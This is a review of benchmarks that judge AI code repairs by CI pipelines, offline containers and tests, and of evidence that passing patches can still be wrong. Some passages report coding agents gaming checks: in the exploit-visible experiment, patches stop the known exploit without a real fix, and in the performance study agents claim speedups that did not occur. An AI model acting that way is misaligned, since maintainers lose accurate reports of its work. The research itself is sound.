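| GPT-5-mini | 455 | 107 | 18.9% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 438 | 90 | 15.9% | 79.5% |
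| DeepSeek-Chat | 416 | 75 | 13.2% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 420 | 45 | 7.9% | 89.3% |

Muna and colleagues state that between 73% and 89% of applied patches failed. By their own counts the lower figure should be 76%.

They take the large gap between applied and passing patches as a sign that a full pipeline is stricter than tests alone. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because a patch can apply cleanly and still be wrong, in which case any reasonable set of tests would reject it too. Measuring the extra strictness would require judging the same patches twice, once by the tests alone and once by the whole pipeline, and counting how often the verdicts differ.

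The models were about equally good at finding the right place to edit, each ranking a file from the reference fix first for 42% to 45% of failures. Yet GPT-5-mini repaired more than twice as many failures as GPT-4o-mini, so most of the difference must come from the edits.

Reading the log carefully also improved the repair rate. In a second experiment, the team replaced the first stage with BM25, the keyword search that SwingArena uses to rank files. GPT-5-mini's repair rate fell from 18.9% to 10.6%, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 7.9% to 1.9%. With GPT-5-mini, running the whole benchmark cost $62 with keyword search and $295 with the original method. That is roughly $1 per repaired pipeline instead of $2.80, so keyword search is better value for someone who can tolerate more failures.

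### Which kinds of failure the models could repair

Muna and colleagues used the logs and the reference fixes to sort the failures into twelve types. One failed run can have several types, and they counted 893 labels in all. Six months later, in October 2026, a larger team led by Muna labelled almost the same set of failures again. *RETRACE* (Muna, Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues, 2026) reported 1,907 labels for 565 failures from 101 repositories. The table gives both counts and groups GPT-5-mini's repairs by the April labels.

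| Type of failure | April count | Repaired by GPT-5-mini | October count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 121 | 43 (35.5%) | 294 |
| Linting | 208 | 37 (17.8%) | 304 |
| Test failure | 115 | 15 (13.0%) | 279 |
| Runtime error | 85 | 9 (10.6%) | 180 |
| Syntax error | 68 | 7 (10.3%) | 14 |
| Failed assertion | 28 | 2 (7.1%) | 48 |
| Dependency conflict | 148 | 10 (6.8%) | 243 |
| Environment | 32 | 1 (3.1%) | 12 |
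| Configuration | 34 | 1 (2.9%) | 172 |
| Package installation | 48 | 0 | 37 |
| Documentation | 4 | 0 | 81 |
| Type checking | 2 | 1 (50%) | 243 |

In the April paper, Muna and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much the error message reveals. A formatter reports which file breaks its rules, and the repair system can often fix the problem by running the same formatter. A package that fails to install may need a different version, a missing system library or a new build setting, and the log may not show which. The other three models did little better than GPT-5-mini on package installation. DeepSeek-Coder and DeepSeek-Chat repaired one case each, and GPT-4o-mini repaired none.

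A system able to run the formatter left almost two thirds of the formatting failures unrepaired, partly because every job in a run must pass. If the same run also has a type error, fixing only the formatting does not count as a repair. The percentages in the table therefore measure how often a model repaired a whole run that included a given problem, and they understate how often it fixed that particular problem.

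The October counts cast doubt on the finer differences. Type-checking cases rose from 2 to 243 and configuration errors from 34 to 172, although the set of failures had hardly changed. The later count probably covers every problem the developers fixed to get a passing run, including some hidden behind the first failure. If so, many of the April "formatting failures" also had other problems. The contrast between 43 repairs in 121 cases and none in 48 is too large to be chance, but it may partly reflect which problems tend to occur alone.

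Muna and colleagues conclude that success depends on how local the error message is, "not model strength". Their evidence is too thin to rule out model strength. All four models were small or old by the time the paper appeared, and the repair system did not let any of them run the pipeline, read the new log and try again, which is how people solve installation problems.

### Keeping the tasks alive

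Long Code Arena deleted broken tasks, whereas Muna and colleagues repair theirs. They rerun the tasks periodically, and when a package version, a runner or an action has disappeared, they change the workflow to the nearest configuration that still works. Sometimes the newer tools report errors that did not exist before, so the team adds the smallest necessary code changes to the reference fix and replaces the stored log.

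Updating the reference fixes to pass the current checks keeps the benchmark usable, but it changes the tasks. If the linter version a project's developers used is no longer available and its replacement flags five more lines, a model must fix those lines too, although the developers never had to. The reference fix then combines the developers' code with later additions by the benchmark's maintainers.

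A score therefore applies only to a dated version of the benchmark. If two groups test the same model on the same commits a year apart, their results could differ because the workflows have changed. To compare a new model with an old one, a group should run both on the same version within a short time.

### Learning from a project's earlier repairs

The October paper examines whether a model repairs more pipelines if it knows how the same developers repaired earlier ones. The history of a pull request is hard to use directly because the developers may have solved several problems over many commits, tried something that did not work, and added unrelated features in between.

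*RETRACE* separates these strands. A language model first works backwards from the final patch to work out which of its changes solved which problem in the log. It then goes through the commits in order to see when each change appeared and whether it was kept. Another step compares the two accounts and keeps only the links that the logs and code support.

The method stores each repair in three forms, from most concrete to most abstract: the specific files and edits, a strategy for similar cases in the same repository, and a general pattern that could help in other projects. When a new pipeline fails, the system splits the failure into a list of separate problems. For each problem, it retrieves up to five past repairs in each form and discards those that don't fit. It also adds to the list problems that have often occurred in the same workflow, even if they don't appear in the current log.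 A coding agent, a program that lets a model read files and run commands, then works through the list. At the end, GitHub runs the complete workflow once.

Muna and colleagues set aside the earliest 30% of failures in each repository as history, which gave them 157 past repairs to learn from and 408 failures for the test. They used two coding agents, mini-SWE-agent and OpenAI's Codex. Codex ran MiniMax-M2.5, an open-weight model from another company, so its results don't measure how well OpenAI's own models perform. Because of the cost, the team tested Codex on only 200 failures.

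| Agent and model | Failures tested | Repaired without history | Repaired with *RETRACE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax-M2.5 | 408 | 19.6% | 31.9% |
| mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 408 | 23.3% | 32.8% |
| mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax-M2.5 | 200 | 23.0% | 27.5% |
| Codex, MiniMax-M2.5 | 200 | 15.5% | 27.5% |

On the full set, MiniMax-M2.5 made about 50 more repairs and DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 39 more. Both gains are statistically significant, as is the gain with Codex, but the gain of nine repairs with mini-SWE-agent on the smaller set is not. The average cost per failure with MiniMax-M2.5 and mini-SWE-agent rose from 8 to 14 cents.

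Past cases helped only after this sorting. When the team gave mini-SWE-agent repair plans that a model had written from the same cases without separating the problems, the repair rate fell slightly below the rate with no past cases, to 18.4% with MiniMax-M2.5 and 17.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

*RETRACE* adds some knowledge that is specific to one project. Its most concrete records come only from the same repository and workflow. In a test on 200 failures with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, these records alone gave a repair rate of 26.0%, and adding the two broader kinds of record raised it to 30.5%. Maintainers could reasonably want an agent that knows their project's usual problems, but the higher rates are a less useful measure of a model's general ability than the rates without history.

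The April result of 18.9% and the October result of 32.8% come from different tests, so the increase can't be read as progress. The October test leaves out the earliest failures in most repositories, and its agents can run individual checks while they work. The instructions for mini-SWE-agent also forbid changing workflow files, which the April benchmark allows. Both papers used inexpensive models, the newest from April 2026, so neither shows how many failing pipelines the strongest models of late 2026 could repair.

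Allowing only one complete run also makes the task harder than the one developers face. Muna and colleagues write that repeated runs take too much time and computing power, and that many workflows are hard to reproduce locally. Their agents therefore see GitHub's results only after they finish working. The developers could push a change, read the new log and push again. They made a median of three commits between the failing run and the passing one, although some of those commits contained other work.

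## The case for freezing the pipeline into an offline test environment

Tasks that run on GitHub break as packages and runners change, so maintainers have to keep repairing or deleting the tasks. Other researchers use the pipeline only once, to find out which operating system, compiler and packages a project needs. They run the workflow on a working version of the code, save the container with everything the workflow installed, and test patches in copies of that container. The copies have no network connection, and the researchers judge each patch only by the project's tests.

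Advocates of freezing argue that a pipeline is most valuable as a set of setup instructions. Developers run the commands in a workflow file all the time, so it is usually a better guide to installing the software than a README that nobody has updated. Once the software is installed, whether a patch fixes a bug depends on how the program behaves, and the tests are usually the only part of the pipeline that runs it. The other checks can fail for reasons unrelated to the bug. A stored container also lets two groups test two models a year apart on identical software, without reinstalling the packages for every patch.

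### Build failures that are not bugs

The first large dataset of this kind came from Travis CI, then the most popular CI service for GitHub projects. Travis CI began running jobs in Docker containers in late 2014. It published many of the images, along with a program that turned a project's CI settings into a shell script, so outsiders could rerun an old job on nearly the same system.

To build *BugSwarm* (Tomassi, Dmeiri and colleagues, 2019), the team searched the CI histories of 670 Java and Python projects for a failed build followed directly by a passing one. They paired the jobs that ran with the same settings, which gave 447,790 pairs. They could still find both the code and a matching image for 101,265 of these. They had time to rerun 55,586 of those pairs, five times each, and compared the new logs with the originals. The build status, the number of tests and the names of the failed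 tests all had to match.

Only 3,091 pairs, or 5.6%, matched at least once. Much of the old environment had already disappeared. When Tomassi and colleagues inspected 100 of the pairs that never matched, about 30% of the jobs had missing or incompatible packages, and roughly another 30% had dead web addresses or network problems.

Durieux and Abreu (2019), in *Critical Review of BugSwarm for Fault Localization and Program Repair*, found that 112 of BugSwarm's 3,091 pairs (3.6%) were useful for testing automatic repair tools. Later papers often cite this result as 96.4% of BugSwarm being unsuitable.

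The repair tools of the time needed a failing test to work from, and they could edit only source code. Durieux and Abreu first removed the pairs that had not matched in all five runs. They then removed more than a thousand duplicates, which exist because one failing commit can break several jobs in a matrix. Of the 1,767 pairs with distinct failing commits, 1,062 had failed because of tests. Most of these dropped out too, because the developers' change also touched a test, a configuration file or a document. That left 163 pairs, which the two researchers read by hand. They judged 112 to be bug fixes and 40 to be something else, and could not decide about 11. (A summary box in the same paper gives 99 bug fixes among 146 pairs.)

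Tomassi and Rubio-González (2019), in *A Note About*, replied that the critics had confused jobs with builds and miscounted the storage the dataset needs. They added that they had never meant BugSwarm for a single use, and that researchers could filter it for the pairs they wanted. They did not dispute the figure of 112.

The two positions are compatible. The 3.6% measures how well the dataset suited one kind of tool in 2019, and CI-Repair-Bench deliberately collects many of the kinds of failure that were rejected, such as style violations and packages that won't install. The rule about source code also matters less now, because today's coding agents can edit any file. But the critics were right that a build can go from failing to passing without anyone fixing a bug. In some of the pairs, the developers had commented out the failing test.

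Durieux and Abreu also noted that BugSwarm's images don't contain the packages each program depends on. The job downloads them when it runs, so a pair that works today can break if a package disappears. Tomassi and colleagues acknowledged that their pairs could break this way and retested them periodically.

### Saving the packages along with the code

Saavedra, Silva and Monperrus (2024), in *GitBug-Actions*, describe a tool that does store the packages. It works with GitHub Actions and runs the workflows locally with act. It first looks through a repository's workflow files for commands that run tests, such as `mvn test`, and then changes those workflows in four ways:

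- It sets the operating system to `ubuntu-latest`, because act needs a Linux container.
- It reduces the matrix to its first combination.
- It deletes every job except those that contain tests and those that the test jobs need.
- It alters the test commands so that they write a report with the result of each test.

In the date parser's workflow from the first section, this reduces four jobs to one, which runs on Linux with Python 3.12. As Saavedra and colleagues describe it, the tool removes whole jobs but not single steps. Ruff and Mypy are in the same job as pytest, so they would still run, and an unused import would still block the tests. If the project kept its linter in a separate job, the import would have no effect.

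The tool then searches the project's history for bug fixes. It divides each commit's changes into source code, tests and everything else, and looks for two patterns.

In the first pattern, two successive commits pass, and the second changes both source code and tests. The tool adds the new tests to the older code and runs them. If they fail there, the older code contained a bug that the existing tests had missed. A developer who fixes the date parser and adds a test for 29 February 2024 would produce this pattern. SWE-bench also looks for this pattern.

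In the second pattern, the first commit fails and the next one, which changes only the source code, passes. This happens when a developer breaks something that an existing test covers and then repairs it. The tests stay the same, so nobody can have made the build pass by deleting one.

The division into three parts recovers many fixes that Durieux and Abreu's filters would reject. If a developer fixes a bug and edits the documentation in one commit, the tool can take the source code change alone. It also gives the buggy and fixed versions the same configuration files, including the list of required packages, so both can run in the same container.

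Finally, the tool runs the tests on the fixed version and saves the container with everything installed in it. It reruns each case in this container without a network connection and keeps the case only if every test gives the same result each time. Saavedra and colleagues used five runs, which will miss a test that fails only rarely.

### How many fixes survive

Saavedra and colleagues tried the tool on commits made to Go projects in January 2023. The same three researchers then used it to build a much larger Java collection, *GitBug-Java* (Silva, Saavedra and Monperrus, 2024). The table covers both collections, from the first search to the final set.

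| Stage | Go, January 2023 | Java, January to October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories matching the search | 21,891 | 66,042 |
| Repositories with a single test workflow, which the tool tried | 3,465 | not reported |
| Repositories that gave test results locally | 1,626 | 1,363 |
| Commits examined | 9,567 | 51,276 |
| Candidate fixes | 33 | 348 |
| Fixes with stable results offline | 21 | 228 |
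| Fixes kept after manual review | 17 | 199 |

The losses have different causes. Of the 3,465 Go repositories, 46.9% produced test results, so act or the report reader failed on more than half. The next drop, from 9,567 commits to 33 candidates, happened mostly because few commits fix a bug that a test exposes. Freezing the environment removed another 12 of the 33: six had flaky tests and six could not run offline. In Java it removed a similar proportion, 120 of 348. The remaining bug fixes are not a random sample, so the results may not apply to bug fixes in general.

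Some of the Java fixes were lost because packages disappeared between the day the tool found the fix and the day it saved the container. Before counting the 348 candidates, Silva and colleagues had also excluded 160 others that changed no source code. These may have included real repairs to build settings, but such repairs don't belong in a benchmark of program bugs.

The yield is still large enough to be useful. The Go run took 54 hours on one large server, and Saavedra and colleagues estimate 516 hours for a full year of commits. At 17 fixes a month, a year would produce about 200. The stored Java environments average 412 MiB each, and CERN's Zenodo archive holds the files needed to rebuild them. However, more than half of the 199 Java fixes come from two projects. Traccar, a GPS vehicle-tracking program, supplies 81, and the HTML library jsoup supplies 29.

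Freezing the pipeline doesn't keep the test problems new to later models. Silva and colleagues chose fixes from 2023 because the language models of the time had been trained on older data. Models released in 2026 were probably trained on many of those fixes, so a high score could partly reflect memorization. Anyone who wants new problems has to run the collection again.

### Checking a stored job against its original log

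GitBug-Actions checks that a stored environment gives the same result every time, but that result could still differ from the one GitHub gave the developers. *ActionsRemaker*, by Zhu, Guan and colleagues (2023), presents a tool that compares the two results. Like BugSwarm, whose search software it reuses, the tool starts from a particular past job.

The tool downloads the job's log, the exact version of the code and the source code of each action. If the workflow specifies `ubuntu-latest`, the tool uses the log to identify which version of Ubuntu the job ran on. It converts the workflow into a shell script and packs everything into an image. Zhu and colleagues then run the script and check the results against the original log, comparing the numbers of tests that ran, passed, failed and were skipped, and the names of the failed tests.

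In a test of 180 pairs of a failing and a passing job from 67 repositories, 130 (72.2%) matched. Of the 50 that didn't, 23 gave different test results, mainly because of flaky tests. Ten lacked software that GitHub's runners have preinstalled, such as the MySQL database, and eight needed packages or outside services that no longer responded. The other nine had various technical faults.

Zhu and colleagues compare the 72.2% with BugSwarm's 5.6%, but the samples are very different. They picked 87 of the pairs by hand because the jobs used popular features of GitHub Actions. Most of the rest were recent, and the team had already removed jobs that needed secrets, started Docker themselves or ran on an unsupported operating system. The result shows that a container can faithfully reproduce many recent Linux jobs, but it doesn't measure the success rate for GitHub projects in general.

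Saavedra and colleagues knew of this tool but chose act because they considered it more mature and reliable. Using act makes fixes easier to collect, but the results are not compared with the original log. A builder who wants both could collect fixes with GitBug-Actions and compare each stored result with GitHub's log while the log still exists.

### Environments that agents build

Since 2025, many teams have had AI agents do the setup instead. An agent explores the repository, installs what seems necessary, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests run. The team then saves the resulting environment as an image. The team pays for the agents, but reusing a working environment costs little. *Change2Task* (2026) studies how many tasks a single environment can support.

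These systems differ in how much they use the project's CI files. *SWE-Hub* (Qianfan Team, Baidu, 2026) is the most explicit about this and divides the work between two agents. The first installs languages and packages based on build files such as `pyproject.toml` and `pom.xml`. The second searches CI configurations, among other places, for the command that runs the tests, then tries the commands it finds. It uses the CI files as hints and never runs the whole workflow.

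SWE-Hub accepts an environment once the tests run and produce a readable report, even if some of them fail, so a real bug in the project doesn't disqualify a sound environment. But a test can also fail because a system library is missing. SWE-Hub's repair tasks count only tests that pass on the original code, so they ignore any test that the environment breaks, and a patch can damage the feature that test covers without penalty. Each task refers to the accepted environment's image by its digest, a fingerprint computed from the image's contents. A later update therefore can't replace the image unnoticed, which could happen with the `full-latest` tag in SwingArena's log.

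*RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system whose agent reads "potential configuration and instruction files", without singling out CI files, and can search the web for help with errors. The system accepts an environment if most tests pass, including those for the program's core functions, and by this standard it succeeds with 78% of repositories. Li and colleagues checked 100 accepted environments by hand and found two incomplete builds.

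Agents in other papers use similar evidence. The agent in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) works out a project's dependencies from files such as `setup.py` and the README. In *daVinci-Env* (2026), one agent reports what it finds in the repository, such as special requirements in the README, and another writes the image's build instructions and revises them when the tests fail.

*Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested two systems, RepoLaunch and SWE-Factory's group of agents, SWE-Builder, on 334 issues from 40 repositories in nine languages. For each issue, the agents had to produce a working environment and a test script that failed on the original code and passed with the reference fix. The paper doesn't mention a CI workflow in its description of either system.

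With SWE-Builder, the best of ten models succeeded on 37.7% of the issues. On average, SWE-Builder reached 30.6% and RepoLaunch 8.9%. The most common problem was an image that would not build, which accounted for 36% of SWE-Builder's outcomes. Go projects were easiest, because Go has one standard way to install packages and run tests. Success rates were much lower for C++, Java and Rust projects.

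RepoLaunch's success rates of 8.9% and 78% measure different things. Fu and colleagues used an early version, which they had extended, and required a test script that detects a particular bug. Li and colleagues used a later version and required only that the project build and most of its tests pass. The models Fu and colleagues tested, such as DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are also well over a year old, so their success rates are weak evidence of what agents can do in late 2026.

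Fu and colleagues did not test whether agents do better when they have the project's workflow files. This would be worth testing because these files often contain the exact installation commands the agents are trying to guess. Without them, an agent can settle on a setup in which the tests run but the Python version or an optional package differs from the one the developers use.

An agent-built benchmark must also distinguish a test that fails from one that can't run. *SWE-Factory* calls the second case "error2pass" and recommends filtering it out. Suppose the date parser's developers add a function called `is_leap_year` and a test that imports it. On the old code, the test file crashes before checking any dates. The reference fix makes the test pass, but so would any patch that adds a function with that name and happens to satisfy the test. A patch that fixes the parser without adding the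 function would fail.

### A CI benchmark that runs no workflows

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces what it calls the first repository-level benchmark built on the "Continuous Integration loop". The name can be misleading, because "CI" here refers to a cycle of testing and editing. The paper describes running each project's tests with pytest, but does not describe running the project's CI workflows.

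Each task consists of two versions of a Python project, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. The models start with the older version and have up to 20 rounds to make it pass the newer version's tests. In each round, an architect agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and then a programmer agent edits the code. Neither agent may run the tests; the benchmark runs them after each round.

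A program builds the environment image from the newer version's configuration and dependency files. If the tests can't start because a package is missing, the program adds it and tries again. One image works for the whole period because Chen and colleagues chose only periods when the project's dependencies did not change. The benchmark therefore leaves out dependency upgrades, a common part of maintaining software.

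The score measures progress over all the rounds. Let *n*(*c*) be the number of tests that code *c* passes, *c*₀ the starting version and *c*\* the developers' later version. If the code passes at least as many tests as at the start, its score is

*a*(*c*) = (*n*(*c*) − *n*(*c*₀)) / (*n*(*c*\*) − *n*(*c*₀)).

If it passes fewer, the divisor is *n*(*c*₀) instead, so a score of −1 means every test that used to pass now fails. The final score, EvoScore, is a weighted average over the rounds, with weight γ*ⁱ* for round *i*. A γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight.

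Suppose a project passes 200 tests at the start and the developers' version passes 250. A model reaches 225 in the first round, which scores 0.5, and falls to 180 in the second, which scores −0.1. With γ = 1 the average is 0.2, and with γ = 2 it is 0.1. Because the formula uses only the total number of passing tests, a model that fixes ten failing tests and breaks ten others scores the same as one that changes nothing.

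Chen and colleagues therefore also report how often a model gets through a whole task without breaking a test that had passed. Most of the 20 models did this in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two Claude Opus models did it in more than half. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the benchmark has since grown from 100 tasks to 226, and describes the tests as the signal that drives each round.

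On solved tasks, SWE-CI compares the models' code with the developers' using the linter Pylint, which checks Python style, and an index of how hard code is to maintain. Fifteen of the 20 models did better than the developers on style, and all 20 did worse on maintainability. Neither measure affects the EvoScore, so a model can ignore the project's own style rules without lowering its score.

### What a test-only verdict leaves out

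Durieux and Abreu's count of failure types gives a rough idea of how much linters, documentation builds and similar checks contribute. Of the 1,767 distinct failures, 339 (19%) came from style rules, documentation, licence headers or a check that the program's interface still matched the previous version, all of which tests would normally miss. However, the 170 documentation failures all came from a single project, and excluding them lowers the share to about 11%. Another 10% were compilation errors, which running only the tests would still catch because the tests can't start.

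The share is probably higher in newer projects, since linting was the most common type of failure in CI-Repair-Bench's count. Neither count comes from patches written by AI models, which may break different rules than people do.

Packaging errors can also go unnoticed. Suppose a model fixes the date parser by adding a data file with calendar rules but leaves that file out of the package. The tests pass if they run in the repository's directory, where the file exists, but users who install the package get a parser that crashes. A pipeline that builds the package, installs it and runs the tests on the installed copy would catch this.

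The opposite error can occur when a correct patch needs a new package. The real pipeline downloads the package, but an offline container can't, so the patch fails. The stored container has the packages that the reference fix needs, so patches that solve the problem another way are at a disadvantage. RepoLaunch reduces this problem by saving commands that reinstall changed dependencies, but these commands need a network connection or a local copy of the packages.

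A single container also covers only one combination from the matrix. In Python, the date format `%-d` prints a day without a leading zero on Linux but causes an error on Windows. A patch that uses it would pass in GitBug-Actions and fail two of the date parser's four jobs. RepoLaunch builds Windows containers as well as Linux ones, and Li and colleagues sampled 600 Windows-specific issues for a separate set of tasks. But each task still runs in one environment, so the benchmark doesn't check whether a fix for Windows breaks the program on Linux.

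Finally, a stored test environment can lose checks that depend on several jobs. GitBug-Actions keeps the jobs that the tests need, such as one that compiles the program, but deletes those that run after the tests. Some projects have a final job that combines the coverage reports from the whole matrix and fails if the tests no longer run enough of the code. A patch that adds a large untested function could pass every test and still fail that job.

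## The case that a passing pipeline is not enough

A benchmark can run every job in a project's pipeline on GitHub's own machines and still accept a patch that fixes nothing. Critics of CI verdicts therefore treat a pass as a minimum requirement. It shows that the patch satisfies the checks the developers happened to write, but someone still has to find out whether it solves the problem.

### The patch that changes nothing

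Suppose a user reports that a library's date parser rejects 29 February 2024, and none of the project's tests covers that date. The linter, type checker and tests all pass on the main branch despite the bug, so they would also pass if a model submitted no edits or only corrected a spelling mistake in a comment.

This will happen with most reported bugs. A project that requires its pipeline to pass before merging keeps out the bugs its checks can detect, so the bugs that reach users are mostly ones they can't. The pipeline is therefore weakest on the problems used in issue-based benchmarks.

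Suppose models submit 100 patches for the date parser and 40 of them fix it. Of the other 60, 10 break something that an existing test covers, and 50 break nothing but fail to fix the parser. The existing pipeline passes 90 patches, of which only 40 are correct. It accepts 50 of the 60 wrong patches, a false acceptance rate of 83%.

Now the benchmark adds one test that requires the parser to accept 29 February 2024. The test fails on the old code, so it also fails on every patch that leaves the parser's behaviour unchanged. If it catches 45 of the 50 harmless but useless patches, the other five still pass, along with the 40 correct patches, and the false acceptance rate drops to 8%. Those five might accept 29 February in every year.

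The added test has to fail before the fix. A test that the parser accepts 28 February 2024 would pass both before and after the fix, so it would not show whether the fix works.

### Security fixes that leave the hole open

In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) measured how little a project's existing tests reveal about a bug they were not written for. They collected 112 old security-related bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. Each bug comes with an exploit, an input or small program that triggers the bug.

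A coding agent received a description of each bug and wrote a patch. Le and colleagues then built the patched program, ran the exploit ten times, and ran the project's existing tests. Finally, they added the tests the developers had written for their own fix and reran the tests.

| Model | Exploit no longer works | Existing tests pass | Tests pass with the developers' additions |
|---|---|---|---|
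| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

At least 19.6% of the patches generated with Claude Sonnet 4.0 passed the existing tests while the exploit still worked. The existing tests also rank the models incorrectly, since Sonnet 4.0 has the highest pass rate on them and the lowest on both of the other measures.

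A patch that also stops the exploit can still be wrong. Because of a bug in PHP, a language for web servers, calling `range(9.9, [])` caused a crash. PHP's developers corrected the faulty condition that decides how to treat the two arguments. Another possible patch reports an error unless both arguments are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests, but the second breaks `range(9.9, '0')`, which should return a list of numbers. Only the test that the developers added with their fix catches this.

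Models also get better at passing a check they can see. Le and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 62 Go bugs with the exploit's source code in the prompt. The number of patches that stopped the exploit rose from 43 to 59, but the number that passed the developers' tests rose only from 26 to 30. Most of the extra successes stopped the known exploit without doing what the developers wanted. The same could happen in a CI repair task, where the model can usually see all the checks.

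The developers' tests may also reject some good patches, so the last column of the table probably understates how many patches were correct. This doesn't affect the comparison between the exploit and the existing tests, because a patch that leaves the exploit working is certainly wrong.

### Code that compiles and does the wrong thing

Compilation is an early stage of many pipelines, and passing it is even weaker evidence that code behaves correctly. For *ComBench*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) began with 11,767 logs of failed jobs from the CI histories of four large C and C++ projects (OpenSSL, Bitcoin, RocksDB and LLVM). They ended with 200 compilation errors that they could reproduce with act and that the developers' fix removed.

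In the main experiment, each model was given the compiler's message and the files the developers had changed, and wrote one repair. Li and colleagues first checked whether the failing build now compiled. Experts then compared the compiling patches with the developers' fixes by hand and judged whether each did what the developers intended. The table also includes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4 worked as an agent, searching the repository and trying out its edits.

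| Model | Patches that compiled | Patches judged correct | Share of compiling patches judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 146 (73%) | 82 (41%) | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 116 (58%) | 73 (37%) | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 114 (57%) | 68 (34%) | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as an agent | 131 (66%) | 84 (42%) | 64% |

GPT-5 had 15 more patches that compiled than the Claude agent, but slightly fewer that were correct. A benchmark that measured only compilation would have ranked them in the wrong order, or at least shown a clear winner where there was none. All of these models date from 2025.

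One of GPT-5's faulty patches was for OpenSSL, which encrypts internet connections. The code used an error constant that no longer existed, in a case where, according to a comment beside it, the other computer's key was probably weak. GPT-5 replaced the constant with a general "internal error" constant from nearby code. The program compiled, but it would have reported an internal OpenSSL error to the other computer when the real problem was that computer's key. The developers rewrote the block to send an alert about the key.

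In Bitcoin's code, the compiler reported that `std::span` was undeclared. GPT-5 included the standard C++20 header that defines it. But the project was designed around C++17, and its developers used the project's own header instead. According to Li and colleagues, GPT-5's choice could make other builds of the project fail.

The Bitcoin case also shows why *ComBench* can't give the error rate of a whole pipeline. The benchmark checks only whether the one failing build compiles. Other jobs in Bitcoin's pipeline might have rejected the patch, and tests might have caught some of the other 63 faulty patches that compiled. Li and colleagues also apply a strict standard of correctness. Their list of faults includes patches that bypass the project's own abstractions, even though some of those may behave correctly for users.

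### Wrong patches that pass the developers' tests

SWE-bench runs tests that fail before the fix, so a patch that changes nothing scores zero. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) looked for wrong patches among 877 that three coding systems had written and SWE-bench Verified had accepted.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their pull request. Wang and colleagues also ran all the other test files. They ignored failures that only concerned code style, and reran the failing tests 20 times on the reference fix to exclude flaky ones. Of the patches that SWE-bench had accepted, 68 (7.8%) failed at least one of the other tests. A project's CI would normally run these tests, so this result supports using the whole pipeline.

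Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff to find errors that no developer test covers. It gives a language model the accepted patch and the reference fix, and prompts it to write tests that pass with one and fail with the other. PatchDiff found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%).

A patch can behave differently from the reference fix and still be correct, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 to be certainly wrong and four to be right. They could not decide about the other 51, often because the issue did not specify what should happen.

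One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but in one mode it also rejected ordinary points. The patch turned off the check in that mode, so SymPy accepted ordinary points but also wrongly accepted points with imaginary coordinates.

Extrapolating from the sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of the accepted patches were wrong, which inflated the systems' scores by a little over six percentage points. The projects' full test suites catch 7.8% of the accepted patches, so about 3% would be wrong and still pass every developer test. These estimates count only the patches that were certainly wrong. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the 11% would rise to roughly 30%, and most of the additional errors would pass the full test suites.

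Human developers' changes get through the same gaps. *PatchGuru* (Le-Cong, Le and colleagues, 2026) applied a tool of the same name to 400 recent pull requests from four widely used Python projects. The tool has a language model read the description of a change and the linked issue, then write a small program that runs the old and new versions of the changed function and checks that they differ only as intended.

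The tool gave 39 warnings, of which 24 were real. Twelve were bugs nobody had known about, and the developers have since fixed eleven. For instance, a change to the marshmallow library made it accept file addresses such as `file:///var/storage/somefile.zip`, but it still rejected addresses that began with `FILE` in capitals. Neither code review nor the tests had caught this.

Le-Cong and colleagues also inserted faults on purpose. The projects' existing tests caught 58% of them, the tool's checks caught 70%, and the two together caught 81%. The tool handles only pull requests that change a single function, so these rates may not hold for larger changes.

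Tests rarely check some properties, such as speed. A slow program gives the same answers as a fast one, so a "performance fix" that speeds nothing up normally passes. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) found that only 11% of 1,262 performance fixes by coding agents came with a performance test or benchmark. They reran 30 merged fixes that had changed a test of some kind. Eighteen achieved the speedup the agent had promised or came close enough to meet the researchers' criterion, three fell short, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did on inputs that no test covered.

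Even a real performance test can be too lenient. In one merged fix for the scheduling program Cal.com, the agent reported cutting the time for a calculation from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. The test it added required only that the calculation finish within two seconds, and a maintainer suggested lowering the limit to one. Either version of the test would pass even if the calculation took 700 milliseconds, ten times as long as the agent reported.

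### What happens after the merge

Problems that a pipeline misses can require repairs later. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed merged pull requests from five coding agents and from human developers in popular repositories during the first half of 2025. They looked for bug fixes that changed the same files within 30 days. Two people labelled a sample of these pairs by whether the later change repaired the earlier one, and a language model labelled the rest. When the researchers checked the model's positive labels, 90% were right.

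Over the same period, 3.68% of the agents' merges needed a verified fix, compared with 2.34% of the human merges. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' merges (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week.

The difference is probably real but small in absolute terms, at a little over one merge in a hundred. It is also indirect evidence about CI, because Takerngsaksiri and colleagues selected merged changes without checking whether each had passed a pipeline. The agents may have worked on different kinds of problem. A fix also requires someone to notice the fault. The same agent wrote 69.6% of the fixes to agents' merges, so some projects may have had an agent available to repair small faults that would otherwise have stayed in the code.

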